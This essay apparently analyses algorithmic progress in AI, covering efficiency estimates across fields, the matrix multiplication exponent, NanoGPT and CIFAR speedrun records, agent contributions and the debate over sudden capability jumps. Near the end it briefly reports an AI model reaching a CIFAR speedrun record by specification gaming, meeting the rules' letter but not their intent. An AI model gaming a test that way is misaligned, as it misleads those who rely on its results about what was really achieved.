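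In a separate calculation, Gundlach uses Karpathy's 2024 replication, which cost $672. He attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and 3 to using fewer FLOPs, which leaves about 2.25 for better use of chips. That last factor is a residual, and Gundlach says it could be anywhere from negligible to reasonably large.

The hardware factor also depends on numerical precision. Gundlach takes the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, but at the 16-bit precision common in training, the chip's ordinary peak is about half that. Using the lower speed would cut the hardware factor to between 5 and 6, close to Byrnes's 6, and raise the leftover to about 4. Gundlach rejected 20 passes because they would leave no room for better use of chips, and the lower speed would also weaken that argument.

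Nanochat's leaderboard provides better measurements of individual changes, though only for early 2026.

| Date | Main change | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | starting point | 3.04 hours |
| 2 February | 8-bit arithmetic in most layers | 2.91 hours |
| 5 February | twice as many tokens per training step | 2.76 hours |
| 3 March | ClimbMix, a corpus from Nvidia | 2.02 hours |
| 9 March | changes found by an automated AI research program | 1.80 hours |

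At the same hourly price, the last run would cost about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 figure. The new corpus cut the training time by a factor of 1.37, about 60% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Karpathy had already tried three other corpora without success. He also adjusted the model's size or the length of training at most steps, so the listed changes don't account for all of the gains.

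Scores also vary by chance. When Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times, the average score just beat GPT-2's, but three of the seven runs fell short. His notes give only one result for each of the February changes, which saved about 5% apiece, so chance may explain part of those gains.

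## Comparing rates across domains

Researchers have estimated the pace of algorithmic progress for images, text, Atari games, simulated robots and chess, but in different units and over different years. The table converts the main estimates to the factor by which efficiency grows each year. For Atari and the robots, the ranges show the spread across target scores, not a margin of error.

| Domain | Source | Yearly factor | Interval or range | Period | Cost | Method |
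|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | none given | 2012 to 2019 | training FLOPs | retraining to one accuracy |
| Images | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 (95%) | about a decade from 2012 | training compute | formula fitted to published results |
| Text | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) | 2012 to 2023 | training compute | formulas fitted to published results |
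| Atari | Dorner | 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.3 (4 targets) | to 2020 | samples | published training curves |
| Robots, from state | Dorner | 2.1 | 1.4 to 5.3 (10 targets) | to 2020 | samples | published training curves |
| Robots, from pixels | Dorner | 5.3 | 2.5 to 8 (12 targets) | 2018 to 2020 | samples | published training curves |
| Chess | Vondele | 1.7 | none given | 2010 to 2022 | thinking time | old engine against new |

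### Whether the domains really differ

The yearly factors are higher for text than for images, and higher for images than for most games, but the data don't support ranking the domains' rates of progress in that order.

Images and text are the fairest pair to compare because both rates concern training compute and both come from formulas fitted to published results. The compute needed for a given performance halves every 4 to 25 months for images and every 2 to 22 months for text, so the intervals overlap almost entirely. The ratio of the two rates is more informative than this overlap, which doesn't prove that the rates are equal. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, efficiency for text could be doubling anywhere from one-fifth to six times as often as for images. A threefold difference in either direction would be too small to detect in these data.

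The estimated rate depends as much on the study as on the field. The first two rows both describe ImageNet classification, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between the second row and the estimate for text.

The ranges for Atari and for robots controlled from pixels don't overlap, even though Dorner used the same method for both. The difference may be real, but the robot trend covers only two and a half years on a new benchmark, when researchers were probably still finding the easy improvements.

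Most other pairs in the table compare different resources, such as samples with training compute, or training compute with a chess engine's search time. Nobody has measured all five domains by one method, in one unit, over the same years.

### Other causes of apparent differences

Even a well-measured difference between two fields' rates may come entirely from their performance targets, not from better ideas in one field. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of image classification, harder targets gave faster rates of algorithmic progress, so a field whose researchers pick harder targets may seem to progress faster.

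Two fields whose researchers had equally good ideas can show different rates of efficiency progress if their compute grew at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves on which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose two fields adopt an innovation with this property and discover nothing new for the next ten years. Measured efficiency would rise by 9% a year in the first if its training compute grew tenfold over that period, and by 69% a year in the second if its training compute grew a million-fold, roughly as it did for language models between 2014 and 2023.

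Growth in compute and in the number of researchers can also make unrelated fields progress at similar rates. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat research output as proportional to K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of researchers. If K doubles every two years, its growth alone doubles output every ten years, about as fast as papers and patents have grown. An index of machine-learning benchmarks and the ratings of chess programs both doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk attribute part of this faster growth to AI's rising share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

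Scores that rose while compute was also growing don't measure algorithmic efficiency. Doubling a chess rating also means little, because only differences between ratings are meaningful.

Total investment in AI also rose about fivefold between 2012 and 2018, which Hernandez and Brown think was probably important for keeping progress at the pace they measured. One way to allow for research effort is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, which gives the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Tadepalli collected estimates of this ratio from several studies, with central values of 0.83 for chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for images, and 1.89 for language. Language still has the highest value, but its interval (1.07 to 3.21) overlaps widely with one of the image intervals (0.73 to 2.09) and slightly with the chess interval (0.53 to 1.12).

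Selection is the hardest of these causes to correct for. Researchers tend to measure fields that have a clear metric and a record of improvement, so a field whose algorithms have stalled is unlikely to get a published doubling time. The much longer record of research on other kinds of algorithm gives some idea of how large this effect can be.

### Algorithms outside machine learning

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, mixed-integer programming, some machine learning, and SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true. Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that they mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. If these percentages compare the number of doublings, and hardware speed doubles every two years, then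 algorithmic efficiency doubled every two to four years. This is a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 per year, slower than every rate in the table.

Grace suggested treating her estimates as optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract attention and problems with good measures probably improve faster. One example is mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best plan under linear constraints when some quantities, such as the number of aircraft on a route, must be whole numbers. AI Impacts notes that this problem drew attention because performance on it had already improved, and that progress on other optimization problems was less consistent.

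The best-known record for mixed-integer programming comes from Bixby, the chief executive of the software company Gurobi, who ran successive versions of commercial solvers on the same hardware, using 1,892 real problems from universities and industry. Hernandez and Brown replotted the results by release date and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of roughly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law.

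They caution that Bixby had a commercial reason to show large gains, that they knew of no related field with faster measured progress over the period, and that averaging over many problems makes the curve smoother. On the other hand, they note that the test stopped any search after 30,000 seconds, which made the older solvers look better than they were. With that limit, the oldest solver could have spent at most 57 million seconds on all 1,892 problems, so a 700,000-fold gain in total time would leave the newest one about 80 seconds for the whole set. The long-run figure therefore probably comes from multiplying the gains between successive releases rather than from comparing the oldest and newest solvers directly.

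A later test found much slower progress than Bixby had. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Koch and colleagues measured progress from 2001 to 2020 by running new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones. Hardware became about 20 times faster. Algorithms became about 50 times faster for mixed-integer problems and nine times faster for linear programs, which have no whole-number requirement. A 50-fold gain over 19 years is a doubling about every 40 months, a third of Bixby's pace. Progress may have slowed, or the two sets of problems may have differed, but Bixby's 13-month doubling time is not reliable even for mixed-integer programming.

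Estimates for chess conflict in a similar way. Vondele's comparison of progress since 2010 attributes a factor of 400 to software and a factor of 10 to hardware, but a study by Adamczewski, which Erdil and Besiroglu also cite, finds that hardware was about twice as important as software over the history of computer chess.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced the selection problem by starting from textbooks instead of success stories. Using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they traced the history of 113 algorithm families, each consisting of all the algorithms for one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware.

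The typical textbook problem therefore saw almost no algorithmic progress, and a doubling time of about a year applies only to the minority that improved substantially. Machine learning has no equivalent list of problems chosen without regard to progress, so nobody knows what share of machine-learning tasks the published rates apply to.

Progress on textbook algorithm families is also measured differently. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a draft based on the same kind of data, counts a new algorithm as an improvement when it lowers the worst-case rate at which the number of steps grows with problem size. For example, the number of steps needed to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers (the maximum subarray problem) fell from about n³ to about n. For a million numbers, this is a trillion-fold gain, a researcher told the Computing Community Consortium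 (2024), compared with about 30,000-fold from 30 years of better hardware. For 100 numbers, the gain is only 10,000-fold, less than the gain from hardware. A single yearly rate would therefore apply only to a particular problem size.

These gains also exclude constant factors, such as extra work that each step of the new method might require. Constant factors hardly matter for maximum subarray, because the faster method is also simple, but they determine whether the new method for matrix multiplication is of any use.

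### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method needs about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be smaller matrices, so applying his method repeatedly reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, since the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

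Later methods lowered the best bound to about 2.37, and the last two records before the autumn of 2026 were 2.371339 and 2.371177. OpenAI then released AI-generated proofs of a bound just under 2.258 in late September and of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that human researchers re-proved the October bound in several ways. On 24 November, according to the same paper, OpenAI released a further proof that no method can do better, which makes the exponent exactly 9/4, and formalized the result for the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The theoretical improvement from 2.371 to 2.25 was about 750 times as large as the previous one.

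If the exponent were all that mattered, the new method would need 1,000 times fewer multiplications than the school method for tables with 10,000 rows. In practice it saves nothing at such sizes. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm and calls it "galactic", because the constant factors are enormous. Like Strassen's method, it repeats one fixed identity, which multiplies tables of v by v blocks using r block multiplications. For Strassen, v is 2 and r is 7. Pass needs an identity in which r is close to v^(9/4), and builds it by packing many multiplications of polynomials into fewer ones. With enough variables and enough rounds of packing, the construction achieves any exponent above

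(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

where c is the number of multiplications that each basic packing uses. At c = 10 this limit is 2.367, barely better than the old record, and it approaches 2.25 only as c grows without bound. Getting close to 9/4 therefore takes an extremely large identity.

As a hypothetical example, if the new method's constant factor were a billion times larger than Strassen's, the new method would be faster only for matrices with more than about 10^16 rows. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* says that earlier methods with low exponents also beat Strassen's only for absurdly large matrices, and Maier doesn't expect the new result to change practical computing either.

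Practical savings are more likely to come from better identities for small tables. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a method for four-by-four tables that uses 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice and 64 for the school method. That saves about 2% over Strassen at each application, but the paper leaves tests of the practical benefit for later. There is plenty of room for improvement at this scale, since the November proof's lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions is only 12 for four-by-four tables.

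The new exponent counts as progress under the definition used for algorithm families, although it speeds up no program that anyone runs. Some of the improvements behind Sherry and Thompson's figures may be of this kind, so the share of families in which users noticed a gain could be smaller than the published share. Estimates based on training runs don't have this problem, because a method with a huge constant factor would perform worse than existing methods.

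### How the uncertainty affects a forecast

The spread of estimates matters most when a forecast depends on whether progress is faster than some threshold. Tadepalli built a model of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in chips or in the number of human researchers. In the model, two things must improve fast enough. AI systems must take over a growing share of research tasks, and they must do those tasks with less and less compute. The efficiency condition is

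growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort > 1

If the ratio is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, so the gain from one doubling is larger than the next doubling requires.

Tadepalli pooled four estimates of the growth rate of efficiency. He gave half the weight to the one based on inference prices, which relate most directly to the cost of running AI researchers.

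| Estimate | Logarithmic rate per year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Language-model pretraining | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Image classification | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5 | |

Research effort, which Tadepalli measured by the staff of leading laboratories, grew at a rate of 0.86. The ratio is therefore 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion.

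He also calculated that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the runs with efficiency rates in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

The 45% may be too low because the pooled estimate understates how much the four estimates disagree. Tadepalli set its spread to the weighted average of their margins of error, so differences between the estimates don't widen it. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 2.02 and excludes one of the four estimates. Tadepalli also used the preprint's interval for the language estimate, which is narrower than the one published later.

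The lowest estimate is low mainly because it excludes scale-dependent gains. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to scale-dependent changes, and Tadepalli based the estimate on only the remaining factor of 2.6. Using the whole gain would raise the rate from 0.09 to about 0.80 and the ratio from 1.07 to about 1.2. Whether to include the scale-dependent part depends on whether compute is growing. There is a good case for excluding it from a model that holds compute fixed, but the language and image estimates in the same pool include it.

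The two growth rates in the ratio also cover different years. Tadepalli measured staff growth mostly since late 2022, but three of the four efficiency rates cover about a decade from 2012. If laboratories hired more slowly in the earlier years, the ratio understates how much efficiency each doubling of research effort brought.

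## Measuring how uneven the gains are

A yearly rate is an average, so researchers need a separate measure of lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. The simplest measure is the largest innovation's share of the total log gain, which requires a full list of innovations and the gain from each. When the list is long, the distribution of gain sizes is more informative because it shows how often to expect an improvement ten times larger than usual. Neither measure accounts for time. To do that, researchers fit a trend to earlier results and convert a new result's lead over the trend into years of ordinary progress.

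### Log shares for images and text

For images, the natural list of steps is the series of networks that Hernandez and Brown retrained to AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet contributed a 4.3-fold gain to the 44-fold total, so its log share is ln 4.3/ln 44, or 39%. The same calculation gives the share of each later step, using its gain over the previous record.

| Network | Months since previous record | Gain over previous record | Log share |
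|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 27 | 4.3 | 39% |
| MobileNet | 31 | 2.6 | 25% |
| ShuffleNet | 3 | 1.9 | 17% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 11 | 1.2 | 5% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 11 | 1.8 | 15% |

Five equal steps would have contributed 20% each, so the largest step was about twice that size, but it also took more than two years. At one doubling every 16 months, efficiency would have grown 3.2-fold by the time GoogLeNet appeared, so GoogLeNet was only about seven months ahead of the trend. The record's largest lead was nine months, with ShuffleNet. Its largest departure from the trend came just before MobileNet, when it was about two years behind, so by this measure there was a long delay and then a recovery, but no jump.

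Progress in language models looks much more uneven. The table uses gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for a 2023 training budget by extrapolating curves from small experiments.

| Step | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

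The total gain is very uncertain, but the Transformer's share of it is less so. Gundlach and colleagues obtained a range of totals by varying the exponents. Across that range, the Transformer's share runs from 63% to 78% if the other two gains stay the same. Adding their small-scale estimates for better data and tokenizers would lower the central estimate of the share to 61%.

Using a different method, Ho and colleagues credit the Transformer with a much smaller share, about 20% of the total gain they estimate. But their formula treats the Transformer's advantage as the same at every scale, so it counts any growth in that advantage with scale as steady progress.

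A good part of the gain behind the 72% share seems to have come after 2017, as developers trained larger Transformers. At 2017 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at only about 77-fold. That figure is for a modern Transformer, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 352.

### What counts as one innovation

Log shares depend on how a researcher divides progress into pieces. If each piece is a model, the shares depend on which models the researcher tested. If Hernandez and Brown had left out MobileNet, ShuffleNet would have improved on GoogLeNet 4.9-fold, and its 42% share would have been the largest in the table. If the two versions of ShuffleNet count as one line of work, their joint share is 22%.

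Measuring the gains by component gives a different answer. If batch normalization's 14-fold saving on an earlier network carried over in full, it would account for 70% of the 44-fold gain on a log scale. Together with GoogLeNet's 39%, that is more than 100%, which is possible because such gains overlap.

The 44-fold gain can also be split without identifying specific innovations. Fewer passes through the training images account for 82% of it, and less compute per pass accounts for the other 18%.

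Progress in language models looks extremely concentrated when counted by paper, because two papers, on the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the gain. But the Transformer combined attention with residual connections and layer normalization, which other researchers had introduced, and nobody has divided the 352-fold gain among these parts. Of the remaining 12%, mixture-of-experts accounts for roughly 8 or 9 percentage points, and the four other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested account for the rest, at less than 2 points each.

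Counting several changes as one innovation makes progress look more uneven than counting each separately. The most useful unit depends on the question. For someone worried that a single laboratory could pull ahead, it is whatever one laboratory could discover and keep secret, which might be a whole design or just one component.

### Improvement sizes on 435 benchmarks

With only three to five items, a list says little about how often large improvements occur. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used a much longer one, covering 1,552 record-breaking improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. They converted each error rate e to log-odds, ln(e/(1 − e)), so that improvements at different levels would be comparable. A fall in the error rate from 50% to 27%, or from 10% to 4%, is one unit on this scale. They then fitted

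ln(size of nth improvement) = α + β × ln(n) + random variation

where α sets the size of a benchmark's first improvement and β how quickly later ones shrink. The estimate of β is −0.57, so the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter the size of the first.

Individual improvements vary widely around that typical size. The random part has a standard deviation of about 1 on the natural-log scale, so 95% of improvements should fall between 1/7.4 and 7.4 times the typical size. The top of that range is about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that at most about one in fifty improvements is ten times the recent size. The actual errors support this, since roughly 2% of the model's predictions were off by a factor of 7.4.

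A one-in-fifty case is rare on a single benchmark, but a list of 1,552 improvements across a whole field would include about 30 of them. The rate also relies on pooling benchmarks, because none in the data had more than 13 improvements. With so few data points per benchmark, a field with unusually uneven progress would be hard to recognize.

These are changes in error rate, not in compute. Many of the record-setting models were probably larger than their predecessors or had more training data, so an unusually big improvement may reflect unusually large training resources. Large improvements in error rate also correspond to disproportionately large compute gains. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for image classification, the error rate falls roughly as compute^(−0.154), so when errors are already rare, an improvement of one unit of log-odds is equivalent to about a 660-fold increase in compute.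 An improvement ten times the usual size corresponds to the usual compute gain raised to the tenth power. If the usual gain is 1.2-fold, the larger one is about 6-fold, and if the usual gain is twofold, the larger one is about 1,000-fold.

### The NanoGPT speed records

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, provides a list of improvements tested against the same target on the same hardware. Its founder, Jordan, sets out the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model until its loss on held-out web text is at most 3.28, the loss that Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 reached in 45 minutes. They can't change the stream of training or test tokens. Because results vary by chance, they must submit enough runs to show at a significance level of 1% that the average loss meets the target. Jordan later banned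 some compiler settings that saved a few seconds of training but could take over half an hour to prepare. Almost any other change is allowed, although Gundlach adds that the model may use only about 124 million parameters per token.

Before the records of autumn 2026, Gundlach estimated that FLOP efficiency at this scale had grown 1.61-fold a year since the original GPT-2 of 2019, or about 28-fold in seven years. The estimate holds data and model size fixed. His experiments with colleagues imply almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for models trained with about 10^18 FLOPs. He calls the match "suspiciously close". The two methods agree less well for 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover. The speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain for that period, while the experiments imply 2.85-fold.

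Most individual NanoGPT speedrun records save little time. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025. Excluding the last two, the 74 records cut training time by a median of 1.1%, and only five cut it by more than 4%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a stretch in 2025 when the record fell from near three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By Brunborg's list, that took about 17 records, the largest of which saved 3.6%.

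Early records brought larger gains because the starting program had so much room for improvement. The table lists the seven largest gains and each one's share, on a log scale, of the roughly 400-fold speedup from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds.

| Main change | Time before | Time after | Cut | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min | 30% | 6% |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 21% | 4% |
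| Several architecture changes | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 32% | 6% |
| Extra skip connections and other changes | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 24% | 5% |
| FlexAttention, a faster attention library | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 30% | 6% |
| Hashed n-gram table, new optimizer and other changes | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 41% | 9% |
| N-gram hints | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 83% | 30% |
| About 85 other records | | | | 35% |

Little of the early gain came from original ideas. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 with help from an AI model. Changes it rated shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a schedule, produced a 21-fold speedup out of a total of 31-fold, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. Techniques that contestants imported directly account for 55%, techniques they adapted for 32%, and techniques they invented for the contest for 14%.

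The only record that METR rated a breakthrough introduced Muon, and it accounts for 7% of the logarithmic gain up to March 2026. Two records soon afterwards improved Muon and spread its work over the eight chips. Counting all three as one innovation doubles Muon's share to 14%.

### Two very large records in a row

Before the last two records, progress in the contest looked clearly smooth. The total speedup was about 40-fold, and no single record accounted for more than about 10% of it on a logarithmic scale. The n-gram hints then raised the largest share to 30%. On the same scale, the last two records are about 50 and 160 times the size of the median record since January 2025.

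The first of the two combined a large table of word sequences with a new optimizer, a shallower network, lower-precision arithmetic and several other changes, so it may not include any single large innovation.

The second is closer to one idea. While the chips train the model, Brunborg uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of the tokens that follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in a large body of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps most with text that repeats only occasionally, because a model learns little from a passage it sees once or twice. On some test passages, including lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, the hints reduced the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases,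 such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

Contestants halved the record time between January 2025 and March 2026, a period of about 14 months. At that pace, the hints were worth about three years of progress. That gain counts as a jump by the departure-from-trend measure, at least in training time.

This method is a much weaker example of a jump in algorithmic efficiency. Its table draws on 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the record-holding program of early 2025 used for training. That gets around the usual limit on data without changing the stream of training tokens, which arguably stretches the rule. The method saves time by using more text, so it would look like a step backwards if measured by sample efficiency. The benefit may also be smaller for large models, which are trained on common phrases so often that they need fewer hints.

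Erdil and Sevilla fitted a similar formula to world records for finishing video games quickly and found that percentage improvements shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of earlier records. That pattern fits the NanoGPT contest well until the autumn of 2026, but it would have predicted later improvements very badly. Erdil and Sevilla saw such breaks from the pattern in a few games, never more than one in the same series, and left them out of their model because there were too few to study.

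### Whether speedrun gains carry over to larger models

Jordan accepts that some speedrun methods probably won't work at larger scales, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, but one early test was encouraging. He scaled the program of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. It cost $233 to match the largest GPT-2 on a test of choosing plausible endings, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. The small model was then training 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as at the start of the speedrun, so roughly 70% of the gain carried over on a logarithmic scale, though the two figures use different measures of performance.

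Several methods from the speedrun are also used elsewhere. METR notes that Muon was used in training two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that many of the improvements behind his $73 version of GPT-2 came from the speedrun.

The later records are harder to judge because contestants have had years to fit their methods to one loss target at one model size. Gundlach mentions tricks that work only at a particular scale, such as specific learning-rate adjustments. He also warns that loading data and preparing the chips take up a larger share of the run as times get shorter, and recommends measuring FLOPs and training tokens instead of time. That advice matters more now that a run takes under seven seconds.

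The contest can also miss large innovations. One rule fixes the training tokens, which excludes better data and better tokenizers. In January 2025, when the official record was about three minutes, one contestant reached 2.77 minutes with a different tokenizer, but Jordan listed the run separately because it broke this rule. A method like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute, might have looked minor in a contest with such small models.

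### Other speed contests and AI agents

Muon's design came largely from an older contest, in which programmers train a network to 94% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. According to a separate write-up by its designers, Muon lowered the CIFAR-10 record from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one chip. This 1.27-fold gain is almost the same as the 1.26-fold gain from its first NanoGPT record. An innovation that experts regard as a breakthrough therefore produced less than half a doubling in either contest.

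Large speedups can also come quickly when a baseline is new. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest for models that make predictions from tables of data, in which the record pretraining time has fallen 81-fold, from 74 minutes to 0.92 minutes. As with the early NanoGPT records, this drop probably reflects an untuned starting point more than the pace of discovery.

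AI agents, programs that write code and run experiments with little supervision, have set records in these contests, mostly by small margins. METR found four official NanoGPT records between late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an agent alongside a human. By Brunborg's times, each cut training time by 0.5% to 1.3%, and together they account for about 1% of the gain up to March 2026 on a logarithmic scale. METR rated all four shallow or moderate, but notes that most recent human records were too. One agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months. METR doesn't know how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed. Brunborg's list doesn't name contributors, so it doesn't show whether agents helped with later records.

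Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents working more independently on a version of the contest where only the optimizer and related settings may change, and the score is the number of training steps. Two agents, based on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990, by combining and tuning ideas that people had already published. When the company required the agents to propose new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

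People then retook the lead. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, the best agent needed 2,726 steps and closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, which implies a human record of about 2,600 steps. On CIFAR-10, an AI model seems to have taken the lead, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, though the title indicates that the model followed the letter of the rules but not their intent. So far, agents have mainly added small improvements, which would make progress smoother, but it is too early to say whether they will keep doing so.

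### Amodei's compute multipliers

Public contests may not resemble research inside leading laboratories, where most results stay secret. Amodei gave one of the few inside descriptions in the 2025 essay that contains his guess of fourfold progress a year. He wrote that leading companies frequently find compute multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and every once in a while about 10. A compute multiplier is much the same as a compute-equivalent gain, except that Amodei also counts better use of hardware.

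A single 10-fold multiplier has the same effect as about 13 multipliers of 1.2 combined, so how uneven progress is depends on how rare the large ones are. Suppose a company finds 20 small multipliers and four medium ones for every large one. On a logarithmic scale, the small ones would contribute 42% of the gain, the medium ones 32% and the large one 26%. If large ones were half as common, their share would fall to 15%. Amodei gives no frequencies, so his description fits either case. He was also arguing at the time that the low cost of DeepSeek's models was in line with the existing trend, which gave him a reason to present efficiency gains as routine.

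If efficiency doubles every eight months, a 10-fold multiplier would equal a little over two years of ordinary progress. That is less than the three years' worth from the n-gram hints, though the pace in that contest was slower.

### Hanson's citation test

In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed a test of lumpiness that requires no measurements of compute. Large advances tend to attract more citations than small ones, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, citations in the field should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. Hanson cited a study that divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, and found that the resulting distributions had nearly the same shape in most disciplines. He expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern, which would be evidence against exceptional lumpiness, but he didn't run the test.

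Hanson wanted such a test because Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise past earlier Go programs as evidence of lumpy progress. Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's view of the distribution of advance sizes, just as one big earthquake should hardly change estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur. He added that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. The NanoGPT contest has since produced two, but the contest is narrow, and at least one of the advances was a bundle of smaller changes.

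Hanson later noted the test's main weakness, which is that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The most important paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it improved efficiency by 20% or 100-fold, and every field would have the same citation pattern however lumpy its progress. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted to see evidence for it. But ranking would produce the near-identical patterns found across disciplines, so we can't conclude from them that all fields are equally lumpy. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

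A commenter raised a different problem with using citations to measure unevenness, giving the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until, together, they produced a bomb of about 22 kilotons. Citations could be spread evenly over the contributing papers even though the capability arrived all at once. Citations also miss methods that a laboratory never publishes, including any large innovation it keeps secret to stay ahead.

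## Judging the chance of a sudden jump

People who expect a sudden jump in AI capability usually claim that a single insight will improve capability as much as using many times the training compute would, that its effect will arrive within months of the discovery, and that it will put one developer far ahead of the rest. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a large insight may give nobody a lead if researchers publish it, and a laboratory could get far ahead by keeping a hundred small improvements secret.

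### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that if AI progress came in unusually large lumps, a team that found one might jump well ahead of the others. But research on innovation in general finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, and he thinks computer science has followed the same pattern so far. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. He expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but spread across the world rather than coming from one system.

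Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took DeepMind's Go program as evidence against this. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system becoming enormously more capable in a very short time.) AlphaGo Zero replaced its predecessor's two networks with one, used no human games or handcrafted features, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing itself. As Yudkowsky recalls the earlier debate, Hanson thought that a system's basic design mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialized components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without the Go knowledge that humans had accumulated over centuries. Within two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human.

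Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often they occur. That is true only if AlphaGo Zero belongs to a long list of similar advances. If 10 of the last 1,000 advances were large, another large one raises the share from 1.0% to 1.1%. But if there were only 20 comparable advances and none was large, one large advance raises the share from zero to almost 5%.

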